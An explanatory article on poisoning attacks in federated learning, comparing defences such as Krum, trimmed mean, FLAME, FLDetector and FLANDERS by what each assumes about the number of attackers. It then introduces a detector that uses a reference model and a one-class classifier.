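# Detecting poisoned updates in federated learning with a reference model and a one-class classifier

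## Federated learning and how a client can poison it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners, such as phones, hospitals or banks. Each owner, or client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the result, an update, to a central server. The server combines the updates into one shared model, the global model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the method at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, because photos and typed text make good training data but are often too private to collect. According to Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, Google has since used the method for next-word prediction on its Android keyboard, the Chinese bank WeBank has used it for credit risk, and a group of more than ten drug companies has used it for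 drug discovery.

Because the server never receives the clients' data, it cannot inspect it. A malicious client can exploit this to damage or manipulate the global model by sending a poisoned update, which is one it has altered or trained on altered data. Some defences try to catch such updates before they enter the global model. One family runs each client's model on trusted data and checks whether the network's internal activity looks normal.

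### One training round

Training proceeds in rounds. The server sends the current parameters of the global model (the numbers that define a neural network, often millions of them) to the clients, or to a random selection of them. Each client then runs stochastic gradient descent on its own examples. It takes a small batch $b$, works out how the model's error on that batch, the loss $\ell$, changes with each parameter, and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

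$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$$

Here $w$ stands for the parameters and $\eta$ for the step size. After a few passes over its data the client returns its new parameters, and the server averages what it has received. McMahan and colleagues named the procedure Federated Averaging, or FedAvg, and its averaging step is

$$w_{\text{new}} = \frac{n_1 w_1 + n_2 w_2 + \dots + n_K w_K}{n}$$

where $K$ clients take part, client $k$ holds $n_k$ training examples, $n$ is the total across those clients, and $w_k$ is the set of parameters that client $k$ sends back. A client with 600 of 1,000 examples therefore supplies 60% of the average. The new global model goes out to the clients and the next round begins.

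In some systems, clients send only the change in the parameters, $w_k - w_{\text{old}}$, instead of the full parameters $w_k$. The two are equivalent because the server already has the old global parameters, $w_{\text{old}}$, so "update" refers to either.

FedAvg is still the usual choice. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) listed fourteen federated learning platforms from industry and universities, all of which offer FedAvg. They found no security guarantee against poisoning for eleven of them.

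### How one client moves the average

Take three clients with equal amounts of data and a model with a single parameter. Two honest clients return 1.0 and 1.2. A third honest client might return 1.1, and the average would be 1.1. Suppose instead that the third client is malicious and wants the global parameter to be −5. It sends

$$3 \times (-5) - 1.0 - 1.2 = -17.2$$

and the server computes $(1.0 + 1.2 - 17.2)/3 = -5$.

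The trick works for any target and any number of parameters. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that a single malicious participant can force any weighted average to equal any vector $U$ it likes, provided its own weight $\lambda_n$ is not zero. It sends

$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n} U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_n} V_i$$

where $V_i$ are the other participants' vectors and $\lambda_i$ their weights. Substituting this into the average cancels every honest term and leaves $U$. To hit the target exactly the attacker has to know the honest updates, but a rough guess does nearly as well. If the attacker above had assumed that both honest clients would return 1.0, it would have sent −17, and the average would have come out at about −4.93.

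The more clients there are, the further an attacker's value must be from the honest one to shift the average by a given amount. With three equal clients, moving the average from 1.1 to −5 takes a value 18.3 away from the honest one. With a thousand, it takes a value 6,100 away, which even a crude check on size would catch. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, accordingly suggests that one malicious client may be insignificant among a huge population of phones but devastating among a few organisations. Organisations also tend to take part in every round, whereas a given phone may take part once or never.

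Chen and colleagues think the literature has overstated the danger. They re-ran published attacks with randomly selected clients and uneven data and hardware, and several attacks that had looked reliable became unstable or lost their effect. In one example, the server picks 10 of 100 clients per round, and the attack needs at least four malicious clients in the round. They calculate that the attacker must control at least 71 of the 100 clients to have a 99% chance of that. The argument is good for phones, but it is much weaker for a handful of hospitals that all report in every round.

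### What the attacker changes, and to what end

An attacker can poison a client's update in two ways. In data poisoning, the client alters its training data and then trains as usual. In model poisoning, it alters the parameters or the training procedure that produces them. Data poisoning is a special case of model poisoning, because altered data leads to an altered update. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* conjectures that model poisoning is stronger, but identifies no formal proof. Data poisoning requires less access, however, so someone who can tamper with a hospital's labels but not its software can still do it.

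Attackers also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack is meant to make the global model worse at everything. Much of the literature calls these attacks Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for a participant that may send anything. A targeted attack is meant to change the model's behaviour only on particular classes or inputs. A backdoor is a targeted attack whose effect appears only on inputs that carry a chosen trigger. In the survey's example, the attacker adds a small visual mark to training pictures of green cars and labels them "bird", and the trained image classifier then labels any green car with that mark a bird. The trigger can also be a natural feature, such as the car's green colour, so that the classifier labels every green car a bird and the attacker doesn't have to edit any pictures.

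The detector at the centre of what follows comes from Raza, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Using Anomaly Detection to Detect Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications*. They tested it on two tasks, sorting heartbeats in electrocardiograms into five classes and recognising fourteen human activities from motion sensors, against eight attacks. Four of these poison the data:

- **Random label flipping:** the client replaces the true labels of its training examples with random ones.
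- **Label flipping with feature noise:** the client randomises the labels and also adds noise to the inputs.
- **Label swapping:** the client exchanges the labels of selected examples of one class with those of another.
- **Feature noise:** the client keeps the labels and adds enough noise to the inputs to affect the global model.

The other four poison the model:

- **Sign flipping:** the client trains honestly, then reverses the sign of its parameters and enlarges them.
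- **Same-value parameters:** the client sets every parameter to one constant, such as 100.
- **Added Gaussian noise:** the client trains honestly, then adds random numbers drawn from a bell curve to its parameters.
- **Gradient ascent:** the client trains in the wrong direction, so that each step raises the error.

These names are not standard, which matters when comparing results across papers. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) flips labels by a fixed rule that turns class $l$ of $L$ into class $L - l - 1$. With five classes numbered from 0, this swaps 0 with 4 and 1 with 3, and leaves 2 unchanged. Definitions of sign flipping vary more. The same paper describes it as gradient ascent, which Raza and colleagues count as a separate attack. In *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2025), the client reverses its gradient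 update, not its parameters, and multiplies it by 4. Suppose the global parameter is 0.8 and honest training would move it to 1.0, a change of +0.2. Reversing and quadrupling the change gives −0.8, so the parameter becomes 0. Doing the same to the trained parameter itself, as Raza and colleagues do, gives −4.

Most of the eight attacks are crude. P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, observe that reversed or random gradients are so far from honest ones that existing robust methods easily identify and remove them, so catching sign flipping is an easy test for a new detector. Only label swapping targets particular classes, and none of the attacks plants a backdoor.

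### What the server can check

In ordinary federated learning the server receives each client's parameters and the number of examples the client says it has. It does not receive the examples, the labels or any record of how the training went. (Under secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the combined total of the updates, it does not even receive individual parameters, and a detector that examines clients one by one has nothing to work on.)

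Asking each client how accurate its model is won't reliably expose poisoning, because a malicious client can make up the figure. Even a correctly calculated figure can mislead, since a client that has consistently swapped two labels in its data will score well against those swapped labels. Raza and colleagues add that a client can get a high score on known test samples by including them in its training data, while an honest client can score badly because it has little data, trained too briefly, or chose its settings poorly. Backdoors are even harder to detect this way because attackers design them to leave ordinary accuracy intact. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* warns that neither the global model's training accuracy nor each client's own may be enough to reveal a backdoor.

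### Rejecting an update or limiting its influence

Blanchard and colleagues note in their proof that the server could cancel the attack by setting the malicious participant's weight to zero, if it could identify that participant. Detection methods try to make this possible by examining the updates before averaging and discarding those the server judges to be poisoned. Robust aggregation instead replaces the average with a rule that limits the influence of extreme values, without identifying attackers. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction between anomaly detection, which filters out suspects before aggregation, and robust rules, which reduce the impact of outliers during it.

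With the three values from earlier, 1.0, 1.2 and −17.2, a successful detector rejects −17.2, and the average of the other two is 1.1. A robust rule that takes the median returns 1.0 without flagging any update as poisoned. The two approaches overlap, because some robust rules also drop whole updates.

A false positive is an honest client's update that the server rejects as malicious, and a missed attacker is a poisoned update that the server accepts. Making the test stricter usually means fewer missed attackers but more false positives. How much harm false positives do depends on the federation. With 98 honest clients and 2 attackers, a detector that rejects 5% of honest updates discards updates from about five honest clients every round to stop at most two malicious ones. Raza and colleagues simulated two honest clients and one attacker, so a single false positive would remove half of the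 honest contributions.

False positives are a particular worry because honest clients differ from one another. Data is IID (independent and identically distributed) when every example comes independently from the same source. Client data is generally non-IID: clients differ in their mix of labels, in the features of their examples, or in how much data they hold. For example, *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* notes that photos of kangaroos come almost entirely from Australia and zoos. Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* that clients with different data are in effect pursuing different objectives, so their updates point in different directions, and that small local datasets add noise. An unusual update may therefore come from an attacker or from the only hospital that treats a rare condition, whose data the federation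 most needs.

### The detector in outline

Raza and colleagues start from a reference dataset of trusted public data that includes examples of every class and that attackers cannot alter. The server or a trusted third party uses part of it to train a reference model with the same architecture as the global model. It then records the reference model's activations, the numbers the network's hidden units produce for a given input. An auditor model is trained on these activations. The auditor is a one-class classifier, which learns from normal examples only and flags whatever differs from them.

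When a client's update arrives, the server loads the parameters into the reference architecture, runs the held-back part of the reference dataset through it, and passes the recordings to the auditor model, which labels each one normal or abnormal. The percentage labeled abnormal is the client's poisoned rate. The server leaves the update out of the average if this rate exceeds a threshold it derives from the reference model's results. The procedure never compares one client with another, so it does not require an estimate of how many clients are malicious.

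## What defences without trusted data assume about the number of attackers

Raza and colleagues motivate their detector partly by a weakness they see in earlier ones: "the number of attackers has to be known or not high enough". This complaint covers two separate requirements. A defence should not need the number of attackers as an input, and it should work however large a share of the clients they control. In practice, it should also leave honest clients alone in a round that has no attackers. "Without knowing the number of attackers" can mean any of these three requirements, and the coordinate-wise median meets only the first.

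### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

The median and the trimmed mean are robust aggregation rules that treat each parameter separately. For the coordinate-wise median, the server lines up the clients' values for one parameter and keeps the middle one. For the trimmed mean, it removes the $k$ largest and the $k$ smallest values and averages the rest:

$$\text{trimmed mean} = \frac{1}{m-2k} \sum_{x \in U} x$$

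Here $m$ is the number of clients and $U$ is the set of values left after trimming. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed both rules in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. They express the amount trimmed as a fraction, $\beta = k/m$, which must stay below one half.

Suppose that, for a single parameter, three honest clients send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and two attackers each send 5. The plain average is 2.6. With $k = 1$, the server drops 0.9 and one of the 5s, and the remaining values average 2.37, so setting $k$ one too low loses most of the protection. With $k = 2$, the server removes both attackers' values but discards four of the five values in total, leaving only 1.1.

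With five clients, trimming two values from each end leaves only the median, so the median is also 1.1. The median doesn't require choosing $k$, but it still tolerates only a limited number of attackers. If a third attacker joins and sends 5, the two middle values are 1.1 and 5, and the median is 3.05. If a fourth does the same, the median is 5.

Even below that limit the attackers have some effect: they have pushed the result from 1.0 to 1.1, the edge of the honest range. Yin and colleagues proved that some such effect is unavoidable. For strongly convex problems, whose loss has a single well-defined minimum, no method can get the error below the order of

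$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\left(\alpha + \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\right)$$

where each client holds $n$ examples and $\alpha$ is the attackers' share of the clients. The term $1/\sqrt{m}$ is ordinary sampling error and shrinks as more clients join. The term $\alpha$ shrinks only if the attackers' share does. With 100 clients, ten attackers add about as much error as sampling does, constants aside. The trimmed mean reaches this floor, and the median does too if each client has enough data. The proof assumes that all honest clients' examples come from the same distribution, so it does not cover non-IID data.

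Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues (2023), in *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, describe a different version of "trimmed mean" that averages the $k$ values nearest the median. Here $k$ is the number of clients to trust, not the number to drop. In the example, $k = 3$ gives exactly 1.0 and $k = 4$ gives 2.0.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed in the paper that proved how easily one attacker controls an average, compares whole updates on the assumption that honest ones should lie close together. Two attackers working together can defeat a simpler version, in which the server adopts the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Suppose the honest clients again send 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. One attacker sends 101, which raises the average of those four values to 26, and the other attacker sends 26. The total squared distance from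 26 is about 7,500, against more than 10,000 for any honest value, so the server adopts 26.

To prevent this, Krum ignores the most distant updates. Its score for client $i$ is

$$s(i) = \sum_{i \to j} \lVert V_i - V_j \rVert^2$$

where $V_i$ is the client's update and the sum runs only over the $n - f - 2$ updates closest to it. In this formula $n$ is the number of clients, and $f$ is the number of attackers that the operator assumes. The server adopts the update with the lowest score. Blanchard and colleagues proved that this works if $2f + 2 < n$, if honest updates are independent draws from the same distribution, and if their random variation is small compared with the true gradient.

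Setting $f$ too high or too low can do harm. In the earlier example, two of the five clients are attackers and both send 5. With $f = 1$, each score uses the two nearest neighbours. The update 1.0 scores 0.02, and each 5 scores 15.21 because its second neighbour is 1.1, so the server adopts 1.0. With $f = 2$, the true number, each score uses only one neighbour. The two 5s are identical and score 0, so the server adopts 5. Five clients are too few for $f = 2$ under Blanchard and colleagues' condition, which allows one attacker among five clients, three among ten, and none among three, the number of clients Raza and colleagues simulated.

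A small change raises the limit. In *Fixing by Mixing* (2023), Krum discards the $f$ most distant updates instead of $f + 1$. In the example with $f = 2$, this restores the second neighbour, and the server adopts 1.0. The paper proves that this version is robust for any $f < n/2$, with an error bound proportional to

$$\kappa = 6\left(1 + \frac{f}{n - 2f}\right)$$

With 100 clients, $\kappa$ is 6.75 for ten attackers, 18 for forty and 153 for forty-nine. The guarantee formally holds until almost half the clients are attackers, but it is of little use near that limit.

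### Grouping clients by similarity

A defence that assumes a fixed number of attackers works poorly when the number changes from round to round. Konstantin, Fuchs and Mukhopadhyay (2024) tested this in *ASMR*, with ten clients that trained a classifier on images of colorectal tissue. They set Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that keeps several updates, to exclude three clients per round. Multi-Krum did well when exactly three clients sent bad updates. On a mixture of attacks and faulty images, its final accuracy was on average 2.8% higher than that of their own method, ASMR, which is not given the number of attackers.

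Konstantin and colleagues then gave four clients a 75% chance each of sending a bad update in any round. The average was still three, but by a binomial calculation, exactly three bad updates occur in only 42% of rounds. In 32% there are four, so at least one gets through however well the server ranks the updates. In the other 26% there are fewer than three, so the server has to exclude at least one honest client to remove three. They report that only ASMR stayed robust in this setting.

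A defence can avoid a quota by letting a clustering algorithm find the groups. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021) took this approach in *FLAME*, a defence against backdoors. They point out that fixing the number of clusters creates a weakness. If the algorithm always makes two clusters and the attackers plant two different backdoors, three kinds of update have to share two clusters, and a backdoored update may end up with the honest ones. FLAME therefore uses HDBSCAN, which works out the number of clusters from the density of the points and marks points that fit nowhere as outliers.

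FLAME first clusters the updates and removes those whose direction differs most from the rest. It then shrinks any update longer than the median length and adds random noise to weaken any remaining poisoning. The user doesn't have to specify the number of attackers, which can vary between rounds, but the threat model limits them to fewer than half of the clients. One reason for this limit is that a majority of attackers can set the median length used to shrink updates.

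*FLAegis* (Mármol Campos, González-Vidal and colleagues, 2025) also infers the groups from the data. Its server turns each update into a string of symbols, which smooths out small differences and exaggerates large ones. It then measures how similar the strings are and groups them with spectral clustering, which treats the similarities as a network. If there is more than one cluster, the server treats this as a sign of attack, divides the clients into two groups and flags the smaller one.

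The rule "flag the smaller group" assumes that most clients are honest. With six attackers among ten clients, it would flag the four honest ones. It can also flag honest clients when there are no attackers, for example if three children's hospitals form a separate cluster from seven general hospitals. Because the last step always makes two groups, the problem that Nguyen and colleagues describe could return when attackers use several different attacks at once.

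ASMR relies on something other than a majority. The server computes the cosine distance between every pair of updates, which depends on the angle between them and not on their length. The inverse of a client's average distance to the others is its density, $rd$. Its outlier factor compares the others' densities with its own:

$$OF(p) = \frac{1}{|N(p)|} \sum_{o \in N(p)} \frac{rd(o)}{rd(p)}$$

where $N(p)$ is the set of all clients except $p$. The server sorts the clients by outlier factor, finds the largest gap between neighbours in that order, and excludes everyone above it.

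Konstantin and colleagues argue that this could work even against a majority of attackers. They assume that attackers act independently and know nothing about one another, so bad updates point in scattered directions while honest ones point in similar directions. But independent attackers can also produce similar updates. If six clients each train honestly and then reverse their updates, the angles among those updates stay the same. The six then form a tight group that outnumbers four honest clients, and the server would exclude the honest ones. The experiments had at most four bad clients out of ten, and all ten drew their images from one homogeneous dataset, so they test neither a majority of attackers nor non-IID data.

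### Comparing a client with its past

A server that keeps old updates can check whether a client behaves consistently over time. *FLDetector* (2022) predicts each client's next update from earlier ones, using an estimate of how the gradient changes with the global model. A client whose actual updates repeatedly differ from the predictions gets a high suspicion score. The server then uses a statistical test to estimate how many clusters the scores form. If the estimate is more than one, the server splits the clients into two groups and removes the more suspicious one.

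The method does not take the number of attackers as an input, but it depends on attackers deviating from their own past behaviour. Gabrielli and colleagues note that it averages each client's score over past rounds, which suits it to detecting clients that are malicious throughout. A client that turns malicious later benefits from its clean past. If it scores 1 in each of nine rounds and 10 in the next, its ten-round average is only 1.9.

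When Gabrielli and colleagues tested FLDetector with a new random set of attackers in every round, it did no better than picking clients at random. With 20 attackers among 100 clients, 18% to 22% of the clients it flagged were attackers, compared with 20% for random picks. With 80 attackers, the figure was 79% to 80%. Changing the attackers every round breaks FLDetector's main assumption, so these results show little about how well it detects attackers who stay the same. But *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) also reports that FLDetector failed to identify attackers accurately in many cases, and attributes this to non-IID data. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) criticises existing detectors more broadly for often rejecting honest clients, especially when targeted and untargeted attacks happen together.

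Gabrielli and colleagues' own method, FLANDERS, makes the boldest claim about numbers. They present it as a filter that needs neither prior knowledge of the number of attackers nor a limit on it. The server arranges the clients' models as the columns of a matrix $\Theta_t$, one matrix per round, and fits a forecasting model to the recent ones:

$$\hat{\Theta}_t = \hat{A}\, \Theta_{t-1}\, \hat{B}$$

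The matrix $\hat{A}$ describes how parameters influence one another from one round to the next, and $\hat{B}$ does the same for clients. A client's anomaly score is the squared distance between the model it sent and the model the server forecast for it. The server keeps the $k$ clients with the lowest scores. It then replaces the rejected models in its records so they don't distort the next forecast.

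When 80 of 100 clients were attackers, FLANDERS flagged all the attackers and no honest clients, across four attacks and four image datasets. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it raised accuracy from between 11% and 21% under plain averaging to between 75% and 84%.

The published FLANDERS algorithm takes $k$, the number of models to keep, as an input, though the paper mentions a threshold on the score as an alternative. In the detection results, precision (the share of flagged clients that are attackers) always equals recall (the share of attackers that the filter flags). This happens when the filter flags exactly as many clients as there are attackers, as it would if the experimenters set $k$ from the true number. The results therefore show that FLANDERS ranks clients well, but they are weaker evidence that it can work out how many to reject.

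FLANDERS also needs the first round to be reasonably free of poisoning. It has no history in that round, so Gabrielli and colleagues recommend starting with a robust rule such as Krum or the trimmed mean, and that rule's limit on the number of attackers then applies. They warn that if an attacker poisons the global model in round one, the attacker's next update may look normal. FLANDERS also lacks usable history for clients that the server has not selected recently. It scores their updates by distance from the current global model, and Gabrielli and colleagues expect it to do about as well as Krum-like rules when thousands of phones take turns participating.

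More fundamentally, FLANDERS assumes that honest training is more predictable than an attack. Gabrielli and colleagues followed one honest client and one attacker for 50 rounds and found the honest client's models significantly more predictable under all four attacks. An attacker who knows the defence can reverse this by sending the values the server forecasts. In a test with 20 clients, five of them malicious, the attackers knew which parameters the server used for forecasting and replaced their own values with predicted ones. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy was 25% with plain averaging and 10% with FLANDERS added, which is no better than guessing. Gabrielli and colleagues suggest that the filter was discarding honest models and keeping corrupted ones. They consider an attacker with such exact knowledge unrealistic, and attackers who had to guess the parameters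 did far less damage.

Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025), in *GShield*, make the clean start explicit. Their server assumes that the first few rounds, which they call safe rounds, contain no attackers. In each safe round it splits the clients into two clusters by the similarity of their gradients, takes the larger and denser cluster as benign, and records the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the similarity scores. In later rounds it accepts client $i$ only if

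$$\frac{|sim_i - \mu|}{\sigma} \leq z_\alpha$$

where $sim_i$ is the client's similarity score and $z_\alpha$ a chosen cut-off. With a mean of 0.8, a standard deviation of 0.05 and a cut-off of 2, the server would accept scores from 0.7 to 0.9.

The tests used 50 clients with non-IID data. Attackers relabelled examples of one class as another, and the main measure was how often the final model still correctly classified examples of the attacked class. On one network-traffic dataset, with five safe rounds and 25% of clients malicious, GShield scored 77%, while FLAME, Krum, the median and the trimmed mean each scored below 1%. The gap was much smaller on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, where GShield scored 92% and FLAME 85%.

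This comparison favours GShield. The experimenters added attackers only after the safe rounds had ended, so every method had the same clean start, but only GShield used it to build a baseline. Sameera and colleagues say that their method needs no clean auxiliary data, but an operator who knows that the first five rounds were free of attackers does have a kind of trusted data, namely the updates from those rounds. It is hard to see how the operator could know this without some outside check on who joined the federation.

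### What happens when every client is honest

A defence usually runs in every round, and many of these methods discard information from honest participants even when there are no attackers. Krum adopts a single update, and the trimmed mean drops $2k$ values for each parameter. If five honest hospitals send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 2.0 for a parameter, the average is 1.24. A defence that uses the median gives 1.1, and would give the same result if the last hospital had sent 1.3.

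ASMR doesn't fix the number of clients to exclude, but it always excludes at least one, because it splits them at the largest gap between their outlier factors, and any list of unequal numbers has a largest gap. Suppose four honest clients have average distances to the others of 0.10, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.13. Their outlier factors are 0.89, 0.89, 1.02 and 1.26. The largest gap is between the last two, so the server rejects the fourth client even though it is honest and only slightly different from the others.

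GShield has the same problem in its safe rounds, when all clients are assumed to be honest but the server still updates the global model from only the larger cluster. FLAegis and FLDetector are better designed for this case because they first test whether there is more than one cluster and remove no clients if there isn't. With non-IID data, however, honest clients may form more than one cluster.

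| Method | Number entered in advance | What limits or replaces the count | If no client is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | Assumed attackers, $f$ | $2f + 2 < n$ | Uses one update only |
| Trimmed mean | Values cut per side, $k$ | $k$ at least the number of attackers, and below half of the clients | Drops $2k$ values per parameter |
| Median | None | Honest majority | Keeps only the middle value |
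| FLAME | None | Honest majority | Still clips the longer updates and adds noise |
| FLAegis | None | Honest clients form the larger group | Rejects nobody if it finds one cluster |
| ASMR | None | Attackers do not resemble one another | Rejects at least one client, barring ties |
| FLDetector | None | Attackers break with their own past | Rejects nobody if it finds one cluster |
| FLANDERS | Models to keep, $k$, or a score threshold | Attackers are less predictable, and the start is clean | Rejects everyone beyond the best $k$ |
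| GShield | None, but a number of safe rounds | No attackers in the safe rounds | Rejects the smaller cluster in safe rounds |

### Why the updates alone cannot settle who is honest

Every method in the table assumes something about the attackers, because the updates alone are not always enough to identify the honest clients. Suppose five of ten clients send update A and the other five send update B. Either group could be the malicious one, and the server would receive the same ten updates in both cases. Any fixed rule therefore gives the same answer in both cases, and that answer is wrong in at least one. Choosing between A and B by coin toss is right half the time. A compromise doesn't help either, because if A is 1 and B is 5, any single answer is at least 2 away from one of them.

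Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) argue in *Learning from Untrusted Data* that if half of the data points are real and the fake half has the same distribution shifted by a large amount, no one can tell from the data which half is real. Attackers who control more than half of the points are in an even stronger position, because they can make their points look like an honest majority.

Using past updates does not remove the difficulty in general. Suppose ten hospitals train a model to classify heartbeats. Five have the labels of two classes right, five have them swapped, and all ten train normally on their data. The updates agree within each group and change equally smoothly from round to round in both, and each hospital is consistent with its own history. If the true meanings of the two labels were exchanged, the honest and poisoned groups would change places, but the server would receive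 exactly the same updates in every round.

FLANDERS could succeed against 80% attackers because the attacks it was tested on added disturbances to honestly trained models, and these disturbances left traces over time. The argument does not apply to GShield because GShield assumes that labels are not swapped from the start. These assumptions are reasonable for some federations, but attackers can choose to behave in ways that violate them.

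### How a little trusted data breaks the tie

In the heartbeat example, a few recordings with labels known to be correct would show which group is right. Charikar and colleagues formalised this idea as semi-verified learning. The learner has $n$ data points. An unknown subset, a share $\alpha$ of the total, comes from the true distribution $p^*$, and the rest can be anything. (Here $\alpha$ is the honest share, while Yin and colleagues use it for the attackers' share.) The learner also has $k$ points verified to come from $p^*$.

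List-decodable learning starts with only the untrusted data. Because it may be impossible to single out one correct answer, the method produces a short list of answers, at least one of which is accurate. Bad data either resembles the good data and does little harm, or differs from it and forms a separate group. When good data makes up only 20% of the total, there is room for about five groups of that size, so about five candidate answers are enough.

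For the task of estimating a mean, the result is precise. Suppose the real data has a standard deviation of at most $\sigma$ in every direction. Given at least $d/\alpha$ points in $d$ dimensions, the method returns on the order of $1/\alpha$ candidate means, and with high probability the best of them lies within

$$O\!\left(\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{\alpha}}\right)$$

of the true mean. Leaving the constant aside, the bound is about $1.7\sigma$ when half of the data is real, $3.4\sigma$ at 20% and $8.6\sigma$ at 5%. If at least 51% is real, a single candidate is enough, which is the honest-majority condition again.

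The verified points are then used to choose one of the candidates. Charikar and colleagues argue informally that choosing among $m$ candidates takes on the order of $\log m$ verified points, because the points only have to distinguish the candidates. If the candidates are 1 and 5, a single noisy verified value of 1.3 strongly favours 1, although it would be a poor estimate of the mean by itself. For some losses that depend on the data through a single weighted sum, Charikar and colleagues prove a guarantee that needs only one verified point and has a limited probability of failure. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that the approach can be useful with far fewer verified points than the data has dimensions.

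The theorem does not carry over directly to a federation that trains neural networks:

- **Convexity:** the general results require convex losses, whose surface has no separate valleys, and neural networks do not have them.
- **Dimensions:** treating each client's update as one data point, a model with a million parameters and 20% honest clients would need five million clients to meet the condition for estimating a mean.
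- **Classification:** even for a simple linear classifier, Charikar and colleagues call their bound essentially vacuous, because a model that ignores its input already satisfies it.
- **Matching data:** the real points and the verified points must come from the same distribution. Non-IID clients break this condition, and so does a public dataset that differs from what the clients hold.

According to *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, earlier algorithms could produce only low-accuracy lists, so the learner's final answer was inaccurate even if it chose the best candidate on the list. The paper notes that other researchers had posed the best achievable error rates for semi-verified learning as an open question.

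The length of the list depends on $\alpha$, so someone still has to choose the smallest honest share to plan for. Detectors that test each client separately against trusted data, such as FLTrust and the detector of Raza and colleagues, don't require this choice. Their main assumption is about how closely the trusted data resembles honest clients' data, rather than how many attackers there are.

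## The reference model and the features taken from each client's model

Raza and colleagues' detector compares each client's model with a reference model trained only on trusted data. This works only if an honest client's model produces internal activations similar to the reference model's. Raza and colleagues use two findings about neural networks to infer that it will, but neither quite supports the inference.

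### From the reference dataset to the recordings

After training the reference model on one part of the reference dataset, the server records the model's activations on both that part and the held-out part. The auditor model learns only from the activations on the training part, but both sets of activations help determine the rejection threshold.

To check a client, the server overwrites the reference model's parameters with the client's and records the activations on the held-out part in the same way. (If clients send only changes, it first adds them to the current global model.)

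Every client's model receives the same held-out inputs, so any difference between two clients' recordings comes from their parameters. The reference model's parameters affect this check only through the auditor and the threshold.

### The audit sample

Each recording is an audit sample, a row of numbers that describes how one network processed one reference input. Raza and colleagues build it by joining three parts end to end:

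$$s = X \,\Vert\, A \,\Vert\, y^c$$

Here $X$ is the input itself, $A$ holds the activations of the network's last convolutional layer, and $y^c$ is the probability that the network gives to the input's true class $c$. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters along its input. Each filter produces one activation map, or channel, which records how strongly the filter responds at each position. With $k$ maps of length $l$ and width $w$, the whole audit sample has

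$$|X| + (l \times w \times k) + 1$$

numbers, where $|X|$ is the number of values in the input.

A small network for classifying heartbeats might take 180 readings as input, or 1.44 seconds at the 125 readings per second of the electrocardiogram data that Raza and colleagues used. If its last convolutional layer has 32 filters, each producing a map of 45 positions, the audit sample has $180 + (45 \times 1 \times 32) + 1 = 1{,}621$ numbers. The maps have width 1 because the signal has only one dimension. About 89% of the numbers are activations and 11% are input readings, and the remaining number is the probability.

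**The input** is the same for every client, so it cannot distinguish an honest client from a malicious one by itself. If two networks process the same input, the squared distance between their audit samples is

$$\lVert s_1 - s_2 \rVert^2 = \lVert A_1 - A_2 \rVert^2 + (y_1^c - y_2^c)^2$$

and the input has dropped out. What it can provide is context. An activation map that is normal for one kind of heartbeat may be abnormal for another, and an auditor that also receives the heartbeat could in principle learn the difference.

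**The activation maps** show which features the network has extracted from the input. Some attacks distort them badly. For example, if a client sets every parameter to 100, all 32 filters become identical, so all 32 maps do too, and their values are probably far outside the normal range. But the maps don't reflect changes made after the last convolutional layer. Many classifiers have one or more layers there that turn the maps into class probabilities, and an attacker can alter only those layers without changing the maps.

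**The probability of the true class** can reveal such changes. If an attacker swaps the output weights of two classes, this probability might fall from 0.95 to 0.03 on heartbeats of those classes. This part of the audit sample is in effect a small accuracy test on trusted data, so it has some of the weaknesses that Raza and colleagues find in such tests, especially if a malicious client trains on the public reference data.

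The probability also has little weight in a plain Euclidean distance. A fall from 0.95 to 0.03 adds $0.92^2 \approx 0.85$ to the squared distance, and no change in a probability can add more than 1. If each of the 1,440 activations differs by 0.05, together they add $1{,}440 \times 0.05^2 = 3.6$. Ordinary variation between honest networks could therefore hide a complete reversal of two classes, unless the reversal also changes the activation maps. The recording procedure does not rescale the three parts, though rescaling them before training the auditor would be simple.

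Raza and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer because they expect later layers to carry more information about the training data. They say that adding activations from other late layers required more computation without significantly improving detection, but they give no figures for this comparison.

### Who builds the reference model

In the preprint's description of the method, the server owns the reference dataset and builds both the reference model and the auditor, but in its description of the experiments, a trusted third party prepares the two models.

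Raza's doctoral thesis, *Secure and Privacy-preserving Federated Learning with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), describes the third-party version in full. The third party splits the data, trains both models and calculates the threshold. It then sends the server the auditor, the reference model, the held-out reference data and the threshold. The server runs each client's parameters on the held-out data, as before, and decides which updates to keep.

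The third-party version keeps the training of the detector away from a server that might make mistakes or be attacked. It does not protect the clients from a dishonest server, because the server still does the check and the averaging. It also requires a third party that everyone accepts, which Raza and colleagues acknowledge may be hard to find if the clients don't trust one another.

### Model stitching

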